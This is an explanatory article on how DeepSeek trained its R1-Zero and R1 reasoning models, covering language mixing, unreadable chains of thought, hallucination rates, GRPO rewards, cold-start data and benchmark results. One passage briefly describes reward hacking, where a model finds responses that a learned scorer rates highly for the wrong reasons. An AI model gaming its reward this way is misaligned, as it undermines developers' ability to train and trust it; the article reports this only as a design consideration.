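# How DeepSeek corrected language mixing, unreadable reasoning and hallucination in its R1 models

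## DeepSeek's reasoning models and how they are trained

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working, often at length, before answering a question. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, on mathematics and coding, and its release sent the US stock market down sharply, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* recounts. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so outsiders can run and test the model.

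Before R1, DeepSeek built an experimental model, R1-Zero, and trained it to reason with almost no signal except whether its final answers were correct. R1-Zero scored well, but its reasoning switched between Chinese and English and was hard to follow. DeepSeek designed R1 to avoid both faults. But when summarising a text, R1 invented or added facts more often than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek addressed that problem in its May 2025 update, R1-0528, and worked on language mixing again in September 2025 with V3.1-Terminus.

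### Training terms

The question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" can illustrate all the terms. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and the 6 multiples of 15 are in both groups, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

A *base model* is a language model that has only been trained to continue text. Given the question about multiples, it may produce an answer or just as easily another exercise, because textbook exercises often follow one another. R1's base model is DeepSeek-V3-Base.

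*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Here an example would pair the question with a worked solution ending in 47. The model learns both the content of the examples and their style, including language, layout and length.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) doesn't require a worked solution. The model produces a batch of responses to the question, each response gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each response against the others in its batch. An *outcome reward* is a score that depends on the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. In this example, a response ending in 47 gets 1, while one that doesn't subtract the overlap and ends in 53 gets 0. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes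 this one-or-zero scheme for the mathematics and coding problems in DeepSeek's training.

The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, in this case counting the multiples and subtracting. R1 places it between two markers so software can show it separately from the answer or hide it.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, not on the quality of the chain of thought. If the correct answer is 47, a response that ends in 47 receives a reward of 1 whether its reasoning is in clear English or switches to Chinese halfway through.

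### From V3-Base to R1

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) report in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that its initial training used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Training after that stage is called post-training and costs much less. Scientific American reports that R1 cost $300,000, excluding the base model.

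V3, R1-Zero and R1 all start from V3-Base, so they share a network size and initial training text. Any difference in hallucination between V3 and R1 must therefore come from post-training.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to V3-Base, with no SFT at all. For R1 it alternated the two methods in four stages, which Wang and Kantarcioglu summarise:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long, readable chains of thought, the *cold-start data*.
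2. It ran RL on reasoning problems, adding to the outcome reward a *language-consistency reward*, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate new reasoning examples and kept about 600,000 with correct answers. To these it added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and ran SFT on the whole set.
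4. It ran RL again, this time aiming at helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

DeepSeek calls the models from the first three stages Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, and the model from the fourth stage R1.

In the third stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the 800,000 examples instead of continuing to train Dev2. R1's habits therefore come less from Dev2's weights than from text that Dev2 wrote and DeepSeek filtered. This made filtering a way to correct language mixing, since R1 could not learn the habit from responses that DeepSeek had removed.

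DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, without any RL. These models have names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but they are separate from R1, so their test results should not be reported as results for R1.

### Language mixing, unreadable reasoning and hallucination

*Language mixing* means switching between languages, usually Chinese and English, within one response. A chain of thought might count the multiples of 3 in English, work out the overlap in Chinese and give the answer, 47, in English. This is the easiest of R1-Zero's faults to measure, since a program can count the words in each language. The Nature Asia press summary of the R1 paper lists occasional mixing among R1's remaining limitations, and adds that DeepSeek had optimised the model only for Chinese and English.

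Language mixing is only one of the things that can make reasoning hard to read. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's responses often lacked the formatting that would help a user find the answer, and when preparing data for R1, it removed chains of thought with very long paragraphs or blocks of code. A simple count can't measure these other problems, so correcting them requires a person or another model to judge what a reader would find clear.

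*Hallucination* is false or unsupported content, regardless of how readable the response is. A response written entirely in clear English may claim that the question about multiples comes from a 1987 olympiad paper that never contained it. The outcome reward is still 1 if the response ends in 47. Readers are also less likely to notice this fault than the others, because spotting the false claim about the olympiad paper takes outside knowledge or a search, while a switch from English to Chinese is visible in the text.

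### Two kinds of hallucination

Researchers test for hallucination in two quite different ways, and the results for R1 point in opposite directions.

In a summarisation test, the model is given a text to summarise, and a hallucination is any statement that the text does not support. In a test of memory, the model answers a question without being given a text, and a hallucination is a false answer. Suppose an article about the Sydney Harbour Bridge does not mention when the bridge opened, and a model's summary adds that it opened in 1932. The date is correct, so it would count as a right answer in a test of memory, but in a summarisation test it is a hallucination because the article does not contain it. If the article wrongly gave the date as 1923 and the summary repeated this, the date would be false but would not count as a hallucination in a summarisation test, because the article supports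 it.

Vectara, a company that maintains a public leaderboard of hallucination rates, measures how often models hallucinate when they summarize text. Its *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reports a rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. R1 did better than V3 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that tests memory. In DeepSeek's own evaluation, R1 answered 30.1% of the questions correctly and V3 answered 24.9%.

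SimpleQA scores measure how often a model answers correctly, not how often it hallucinates. The 69.9% of questions that R1 did not get right include both false answers and cases where it declined to answer, which are not hallucinations. Refusals can be common enough to change a ranking. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, R1 scored 63.7% and V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed R1's lower score mainly to refusals learned in safety training, and said R1 could have scored above 70% without that training.

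The claim that R1 hallucinates more than V3 is therefore well supported for summaries. These scores do not support it for answers from memory, and if anything they suggest that R1 hallucinates less there. Correcting one kind of hallucination may do little for the other. Training a model to stay within a given text does not give it more facts, and a model with more facts may be more likely to add them to a summary.

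### The releases, and how much DeepSeek published about each

The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). The last column shows whether DeepSeek described the model in a full technical paper or only in a release note.

| Date | Model | What it is | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | Chat model built on V3-Base | Paper |
| 20 January 2025 | R1-Zero and R1 | First reasoning models built on V3-Base | Paper, in two versions |
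| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Update of V3, with Chinese writing closer to R1's style | Release note |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | Update of R1, with fewer hallucinations according to DeepSeek | Release note |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model that can answer with or without a chain of thought | Release note |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Update of V3.1, with less Chinese-English mixing according to DeepSeek | Release note |
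| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Successor to V3.1, built for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) | Paper |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 (preview) | New generation in two sizes, Pro and Flash | Paper |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Smallest model of a new architecture, which also accepts images | Paper |
| 17 October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Update of V4.1-Flash | Release note |

DeepSeek's separate list of releases gives 25 March for V3-0324, a day later than the date above. After the April preview of V4, DeepSeek released the final V4-Flash on 31 July 2026 and the final V4-Pro on 13 August. The final V4-Flash has the same architecture and size as the preview, and DeepSeek changed only its post-training. The paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dates from June, before both final releases.

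V4.1-Flash-1017 is DeepSeek's newest model as of early December 2026. DeepSeek promoted it as faster and less wordy than its predecessor, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). DeepSeek's only later release, on 13 November, gave developers access to its search, file-reading and voice functions but included no new model.

The training recipe has remained recognisable throughout. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes SFT, then RL, then on-policy distillation, in which a model generates its own responses and learns from a stronger model's predictions on them. DeepSeek reports no new post-training algorithm in that paper and says all the substantive changes were in the data. V3.2 also has a technical report, linked in DeepSeek's release note, which Releasebot's *Deepseek Release Notes* reproduces.

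The two updates after R1 that matter most for these corrections, R1-0528 and V3.1-Terminus, are among those with only a release note. DeepSeek's announcement of R1-0528 lists "Reduced hallucinations", and the change log describes the problem as "significantly suppressed". Neither gives a figure or a method, though DeepSeek elsewhere put the reduction at 45–50%. For V3.1-Terminus, the change log lists fewer cases of Chinese-English mixing and of "occasional abnormal characters", also without figures or a method.

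Readers can connect a fault in R1 to a training step and sometimes see what the correction made worse. For R1-0528 and V3.1-Terminus, they can only compare output from before and after each update. That comparison can show that something worked, but not whether the cause was new data, a new reward or simply more training.

An outside test result for `deepseek-reasoner` is hard to interpret without a date, because DeepSeek repeatedly changed the model behind that name. Until mid-2026, it was the one name developers used to reach DeepSeek's reasoning models through its online service. It referred to R1 from January 2025, to R1-0528 from 28 May and, from 21 August, to V3.1 with its chain of thought switched on. It later referred to V3.1-Terminus, V3.2 and finally V4-Flash, and DeepSeek set 24 July 2026 as the date for withdrawing it.

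### The two versions of the R1 paper

DeepSeek released the first version of the R1 paper with the model in January 2025. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues), on 17 September 2025. The article is only six pages long, and most of the new material is in its supplement, which covers the training in detail. DeepSeek has also issued a much longer revision of the original paper.

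The versions differ in ways that affect the account of each fault. In the first, DeepSeek mentions in one sentence, without numbers, that the language-consistency reward slightly lowered the model's performance. The revision includes the experiment behind that sentence and scores for Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, so readers can follow R1 from stage to stage. Some results also changed. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, is 71.0% in the first version and 77.9% in the revision. From here on, "the R1 paper" means the revision.

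## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning trained on correct answers alone

DeepSeek built R1-Zero to test whether a model could learn to reason without examples of reasoning. It suspected that human-written solutions would hold a model back, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check a result or reconsider an approach. In the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), DeepSeek explains that it therefore skipped SFT and placed almost no conditions on the chain of thought. This left the model free to find its own way of solving problems, but nothing in the training favoured reasoning that people could read.

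### Questions, template and rewards

This kind of RL needs questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, all in Chinese or English. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

DeepSeek put each question into a short English template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. In the template, the assistant first thinks through the problem and then gives the answer, with one pair of markers around the reasoning and another around the answer. A base model only continues text, so the template makes reasoning followed by an answer the natural continuation. DeepSeek left out instructions about language, length or style to see how the model's reasoning would develop.

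DeepSeek scored each response by adding two rewards with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. A program compared mathematics answers with reference answers and ran code against a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the right markers.

DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's responses with fixed rules instead of a neural network. In a long RL run, a model can find responses that a neural scorer rates highly for the wrong reasons, a problem known as reward hacking, and retraining the scorer takes extra computing power. Fixed rules avoided both problems, but unlike a neural network, they could not judge whether an explanation was clear.

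### How GRPO turns rewards into training

R1-Zero produced 16 responses to each question. GRPO then gave each response an *advantage*, which measures how its reward compares with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage applies to the response as a whole, so training reinforces every word in a correct response equally, whatever its language.

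Suppose the model gives four responses to the earlier question about multiples of 3 or 5, whose answer is 47. All four use the markers correctly, and each reward is worth 1 point.

| Response | Accuracy | Format | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 47, reasoning in English | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Ends in 47, reasoning in English and Chinese | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Ends in 53, reasoning in English | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
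| Ends in 53, reasoning in English and Chinese | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The mean reward is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct responses get (2 − 1.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get (1 − 1.5) / 0.5 = −1. These scores neither discourage nor encourage mixing, because half of the mixed responses are correct and so are half of the English ones.

GRPO uses the advantage *A* to adjust the model so as to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

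min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A*) − *βD*

The ratio *ρ* is the probability that the current model produces the response, divided by the probability under the slightly older model that produced it. Increasing *ρ* increases the first term when *A* is positive and decreases it when *A* is negative. The clip function limits *ρ* to the range from 1 − *ε* to 1 + *ε*, so there is no gain from pushing *ρ* far beyond that range in one update. The last term is a penalty with weight *β*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a reference model.

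The penalty is the only part of the formula that pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, including its use of language. DeepSeek set *β* at just 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. The penalty could therefore slow a change in writing style, but it did not tie R1-Zero to V3-Base's style for the whole run.

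Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, for a total of 512 responses. DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 tokens after that. Both accuracy and response length jumped when the limit rose. Training ended after 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million responses.

These settings do not quite fit the list of questions. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but the list has only 88,000. The list may describe the data for R1 rather than R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero's training data as coming from unknown sources. The list also has no breakdown by language, so it doesn't show how much of the training was in Chinese.

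### What R1-Zero gained

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Early outside accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* by Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) of the Alan Turing Institute, report a final score of 71.0%, the figure in the first version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7% in both versions. The trained model's scores are all well above the average for human competitors.

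The chains of thought grew longer throughout training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. It also suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In DeepSeek's best-known excerpt, an intermediate version of R1-Zero was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. The excerpt is entirely in English and fairly easy to follow, so it illustrates the gains from training but not the language mixing or poor readability.

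### The faults DeepSeek reported

In the R1 paper, DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero "occasionally" combined English and Chinese in one chain of thought. In describing the later training of R1, it says that chains of thought "often" mixed languages, particularly when the training questions were in more than one language.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, show what language mixing can look like in another model, QwQ-32B-Preview from Alibaba's Qwen team. In one example, a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero ends with the English word "undefined". In another, an English sentence about geometry refers to "相似 triangles", where the Chinese word means "similar". These switches would barely slow a bilingual reader, but someone who reads only the main language of each sentence would miss the technical term it depends on.

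DeepSeek also describes R1-Zero's output as hard to read for reasons other than language mixing. After the chain of thought, the part of the response meant for the user contained only the final answer. For the question about multiples, a user whose software hid the reasoning would see "47" and no explanation. R1-Zero also tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek wanted "I" because it thought users would find this more engaging, so this was more a matter of product preference than a fault in the reasoning.

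The last reported weakness is in writing and open-domain question answering (answering questions on any subject). On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' responses to general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and the finished R1 scored 87.6%. R1-Zero seems to have scored lower because it had not learned what a good response to a general request looks like. Missing facts do not seem to explain the gap, since R1-Zero answered 30.3% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, almost the same as R1.

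### How often R1-Zero mixes languages

Few outsiders have tested R1-Zero, partly because hardly any companies offered access to it. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark of abstract puzzles, arranged access through two hosting companies. Its *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports "little to no evidence of incoherence" in R1-Zero's responses. R1-Zero scored 14% on the puzzles and R1 scored 15.8%, although R1-Zero used nearly twice as many tokens. ARC Prize concluded that SFT is not necessary for accurate and legible reasoning on problems with checkable answers. However, it did not publish a count of language switches, and its evidence covers only one type of puzzle.

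Li and colleagues did count them. They gave several models the 500 problems of MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, once in Chinese and once in English. A program removed formulas, common mathematical terms and single letters from each response, then looked for switches between the two languages in the remaining text. The last two columns below show results for the Chinese version.

| Model | Responses with mixing, Chinese questions | Responses with mixing, English questions | Average switches per response | Share of tokens not in Chinese |
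|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | 32.2% | 4.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| V3 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.0% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 0.0% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

By this count, R1-Zero mixed languages in about one in nine responses to Chinese questions. R1, which DeepSeek had trained to avoid mixing, did so more than twice as often. Li and colleagues note that this contradicts DeepSeek's account and suggest that their method of generating responses may be the reason. They always took the model's most probable next token, while DeepSeek sampled more randomly during training, which gives less probable words, including words in another language, more chances to appear. This could explain a low figure for R1-Zero, but it doesn't explain why R1 had a higher one under the same method.

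The last column reduces the conflict somewhat. R1-Zero switched less often than R1 but wrote about twice as large a share of its text in the other language. Longer English passages could produce this pattern, and so could a few responses written wholly in English, which contain no switch. R1 also did better than R1-Zero on roughly the measure DeepSeek rewarded when training R1, the share of text in the right language. Both models wrote less than 1% of their text in the other language, though, so the difference doesn't support a strong conclusion.

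The results for English questions are clearer, as R1-Zero did not mix languages in any of its responses to them. This fits ARC Prize's experience, assuming that its puzzles came with English instructions. DeepSeek, however, warns that without proper control a model may mix languages regardless of the language of the question. The evidence from outside DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero's mixing on mathematics mostly consists of English appearing in answers to Chinese questions. Sampling responses as DeepSeek did in training might still reveal some Chinese in answers to English questions.

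### Why R1-Zero mixes languages

DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's faults to V3-Base having learned mostly from Chinese and English text. It presents this as the reason in the main part of the R1 paper, but in the supplement it writes only that the training text "might be the cause" of the mixing.

The explanation accounts well for which two languages appear, but less well for why they appear together. V3 has the same base model and, in the count above, wrote only about a tenth as much text in the other language as R1-Zero did. Unlike R1-Zero, V3 went through SFT, where the example responses are mostly in a single language. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-32B. The base model mixed languages in 14.8% of responses to Chinese questions, compared with 8.8% after SFT and further training on human preferences. It is therefore plausible that base models have some tendency to mix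 languages, that SFT normally reduces it, and that R1-Zero kept more of it because DeepSeek skipped SFT. The English template may also have encouraged switches in responses to Chinese questions, but that is conjecture.

The outcome reward is probably the other part of the explanation. Because it did not depend on language, any mixing that was already there or arose by chance could persist. But this alone would not make mixing more common.

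Mixing would become more common if mixed responses were correct more often. Suppose that 8 of the 16 responses to a question are in English, with 4 correct, and the other 8 are mixed, with 6 correct. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The average advantage is about −0.26 for the English responses and +0.26 for the mixed ones. Training would therefore favour mixing, even though no reward depends on language.

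Li and colleagues looked for this effect in a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on R1's output, and other researchers then trained it further with GRPO. Li's team tested versions saved at different points in that further training on English mathematics problems. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 86% at step 1,200 and 100% at step 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed responses also scored higher than single-language ones, by 0.14 to 0.26 on a scale where 1 appears to mean a correct answer.

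This is the most direct evidence that RL on outcomes can increase mixing, but it has several weaknesses. Li and colleagues write that mixed responses consistently did better, yet at step 1,200 they did slightly worse (0.56 against 0.61), and mixing still later reached 100%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 64 responses. The starting figure of 25% is surprising, because two larger models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the same kind of data never mixed languages on English questions. A small model that has already learned from R1's output may also not behave like V3-Base.

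The evidence for R1-Zero is weaker still. V3-Base and R1-Zero would make a good comparison because they differ only in RL training. In the count above, mixing on Chinese questions fell from 32.2% in V3-Base to 10.9% in R1-Zero, whereas we would expect a rise if RL caused it. Li and colleagues disregard the V3-Base figure because the model often ran on into irrelevant text. That seems reasonable, but it leaves no usable baseline. They call their claim about RL preliminary because most of the models they compared also differ in other training. DeepSeek found that a reward for language consistency slightly lowered performance, which gives the claim some support, but that experiment used a different model.

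The other faults are easier to explain. A bare "47" received the same reward as 47 with a clear explanation, so R1-Zero had no incentive to explain its answers to the user. DeepSeek attributes the weak writing and open-domain question answering to the narrow range of training tasks. Rules that check a number or run a program can't score an essay, and R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning examples to learn essay writing from.

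## Supervised data in DeepSeek-R1: rewriting the reasoning so people can read it

R1-Zero's post-training contained no examples of reasoning written for people to read. For R1, DeepSeek added such examples in two rounds of SFT, one before each RL stage. DeepSeek's own models generated most of the reasoning in these examples. DeepSeek chose which responses to keep and, in the first round, had them rewritten.

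### The cold-start data

DeepSeek has changed its stated reasons for the first round. In the January 2025 version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek gave two reasons: the data would make the reasoning readable, and it had observed better performance than R1-Zero's (Li and Chen, 2026, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*). In the revision, *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek calls the motivation "primarily product-driven" and emphasizes user experience.

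The supplement describes the work in two overlapping passages, which seem to fit together like this:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning questions, and R1-Zero answered each one several times at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A fairly high setting like this one gives more varied responses.
2. Programs discarded responses with wrong final answers, repetitive text or mixed languages. For mathematics, an algebra library compared each answer with the reference, so two ways of writing the same expression counted as equal.
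3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
4. A language model received these rewrites as examples and rewrote more of the reasoning in the same way.
5. People checked everything the language model had written.

DeepSeek-V3 did at least part of the rewriting. Its instructions included "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." Since the programs had already filtered out reasoning that mixed languages, this step presumably corrected mixing they had missed and reasoning written entirely in the wrong language.

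DeepSeek also used V3 to write the part of the response meant for the user, which in R1-Zero's output had been only a final answer. It gave V3 the question and the reasoning, and instructed it to write a short, well-formatted solution. V3 was not to add steps or conclusions missing from the reasoning, or try to solve the question itself.

For the earlier question about multiples of 3 or 5, R1-Zero might have written "We have 33 and 20, 重复的有 6 个, so 47" (the Chinese means "there are 6 repeats"), and then given only the number 47 as its answer. The rewritten reasoning might begin "I need to count the numbers divisible by 3 or by 5" and then explain why the 6 multiples of 15 must be subtracted from the total. A formal solution would then show 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

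DeepSeek favoured reasoning that starts by working out what the problem requires, then proceeds in detail and includes reflection and checking. It also wanted short reasoning for easy questions, so V3 followed examples and wrote a few lines for sums such as 1 + 1.

Programming questions needed extra preparation because the competition sites they came from, Codeforces and AtCoder, don't publish their original tests. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, and used an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, to write programs that generated new tests. It used known correct solutions to discard invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed mistakes in known wrong solutions.

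DeepSeek has not published the cold-start data, and Marjanović and colleagues point out that its exact composition is unknown. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of it people wrote, or compare a chain of thought before and after rewriting.

### The second round: 800,000 examples

To produce the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples in the second round, DeepSeek had Dev2 answer each question several times and kept only the correct responses. Fixed rules could not check the answers to some of the new questions, so V3 compared those responses with reference answers. DeepSeek instructed V3 to reject responses with wrong conclusions or major errors in key reasoning steps.

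DeepSeek then removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because Dev2's output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". The cold-start data and the first RL stage had evidently not solved the problem. DeepSeek does not report how many responses it removed for each reason, so it is unclear how common the faults still were.

Other developers use similar filters. *Ministral 3* (2026), which covers a family of small models from the French company Mistral AI, describes removing reasoning examples with poor formatting, excessive repetition or unwanted language switching. Even so, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, was wordy and repetitive after ordinary SFT, and some of its responses never ended. Mistral reduced the wordiness by training that model to match a stronger model's predictions. Clean examples may therefore not be enough, at least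 for a small model.

DeepSeek took some of the roughly 200,000 other examples from V3's SFT data and added software engineering tasks such as program repair. The table below breaks down the finished dataset, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens per example | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
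| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

General tasks make up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the text, so most of what R1 learned from was long reasoning about mathematics and code. Nearly all the examples contain a single question and response, which DeepSeek warns may limit R1 in longer conversations.

V3 also wrote chains of thought for some of the general tasks. DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, no technical formatting, and reasoning that began with the user's situation, including unstated needs. In one published example, the task is to write a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along", and the reasoning considers an underwater setting and a rhyme scheme before the poem begins. DeepSeek included no chain of thought for messages such as "hello".

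So some of the reasoning R1 learned from came from V3, an ordinary chat model that wrote it to a specification, and not from R1-Zero's RL. DeepSeek says human annotators checked these outputs for accuracy, and that the added reasoning helped the model interpret requests more precisely.

### Starting again from the base model

DeepSeek began both rounds of SFT from V3-Base, as this table shows.

| Model | Starting point | Training |
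|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on the cold-start data |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on the 800,000 examples |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL |

DeepSeek left R1-Zero's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs it today gets a model with the original faults. DeepSeek instead trained other models on text that R1-Zero generated. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper, describes this as distilling R1-Zero's reasoning.

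DeepSeek built a replacement for R1-Zero, so it is misleading to say that it reversed R1-Zero's faults if that means training them out of the same model. Its results show that a developer can take useful reasoning from a model with such faults, clean it up and train a fresh copy of the base model on it. DeepSeek reports no experiment in which it continued training R1-Zero on readable examples, so it is unknown whether the faults would have disappeared completely or returned during later RL. DeepSeek also does not explain why it restarted from the base model.

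The restart let DeepSeek use filtering against R1-Zero's problems, but filters remove only the problems they can detect. V3-Base may also tend to mix languages, though the evidence from Li and colleagues' count is uncertain. If it does, each restart from V3-Base would bring the tendency back, and SFT would have to suppress it again. That could partly explain why R1 still often mixed languages when answering Chinese questions in the same count.

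### What the training cost

Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips running for about 198 hours. Creating the SFT data took 5,000 GPU hours. Training R1 took another 41,000, or about 80 hours on the same number of chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total is $294,000. The base model cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American.

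DeepSeek does not report how R1's 41,000 GPU hours were split between SFT and RL, but we can estimate it roughly from the SFT data. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. At the speed of V3-Base's original training, that would take roughly 1,600 to 2,400 GPU hours. Restarting from the base model therefore probably took a small part of the total, and RL most of the rest.

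These figures understate the cost of making the reasoning readable because they include computing time but not wages for the annotators who rewrote and checked the data. The cold-start data also relied on reasoning from R1-Zero, so a developer using the same method would first have to train a similar model or find another source of long reasoning.

### How the scores changed

DeepSeek tested each model along the way. The table gives percentages for six of its 21 benchmarks.

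| Benchmark | What it tests | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics (US) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | Competition mathematics (China) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
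| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The clearest gain from the cold-start data is on IF-Eval, where Dev1 scored 25 points more than R1-Zero. Part of this gain made up for the 12 points R1-Zero had lost from V3-Base's 58.6% during RL that rewarded correct answers. R1 finished well above V3-Base but slightly below V3, which scored 86.1%.

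Dev1 scored much lower than R1-Zero in mathematics, by 19 points on AIME and 30 on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the cold-start dataset, which is plausible, since a few thousand examples replaced an RL run with millions of responses. Dev1's programming score rose, however, including from 17.1% to 23.2% on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, so the move to readable examples did not make the model worse at every kind of reasoning.

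Dev3's scores are the best evidence that the restart worked. DeepSeek discarded Dev2's weights and trained V3-Base only on examples, yet Dev3 scored higher than Dev2 on AIME, CNMO and GPQA. Filtered text was therefore enough to pass on Dev2's ability in math and science. Factual recall was less robust, as SimpleQA scores fell after both rounds of SFT and rose again after each round of RL.

R1 never regained R1-Zero's scores on GPQA and CNMO, finishing 4.3 points behind on GPQA and 9.3 behind on CNMO. DeepSeek marks R1-Zero's GPQA score as statistically significant. V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024, before that year's CNMO, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain R1-Zero's high score there. R1 finished ahead on AIME, but by only 1.9 points, compared with 8.8 in the first version of the paper. The AIME result is therefore weaker evidence for the cold-start data than it first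 appeared.

It is tempting to treat the lost points as the price of readability. DeepSeek itself acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond the limits of human ways of thinking. But the two models differ in several other ways:

- **Response length.** R1's SFT examples and its first RL stage stopped at 32,768 tokens, half of what R1-Zero could write late in its training. DeepSeek used the lower limit for testing, so any benefit to R1-Zero would have come from practice on longer responses.
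- **Amount of training.** R1-Zero's RL run used more than twice as much computing time as all of R1's training.
- **Range of tasks.** R1 also had to learn writing, translation and other general work, which could have come at the expense of science and mathematics.

A fair test would be to fine-tune one copy of V3-Base on R1-Zero's original responses and another on rewritten versions of the same responses, then give both copies the same RL. DeepSeek reports no such test, so it is unknown how much, if at all, making the reasoning readable lowered these scores.

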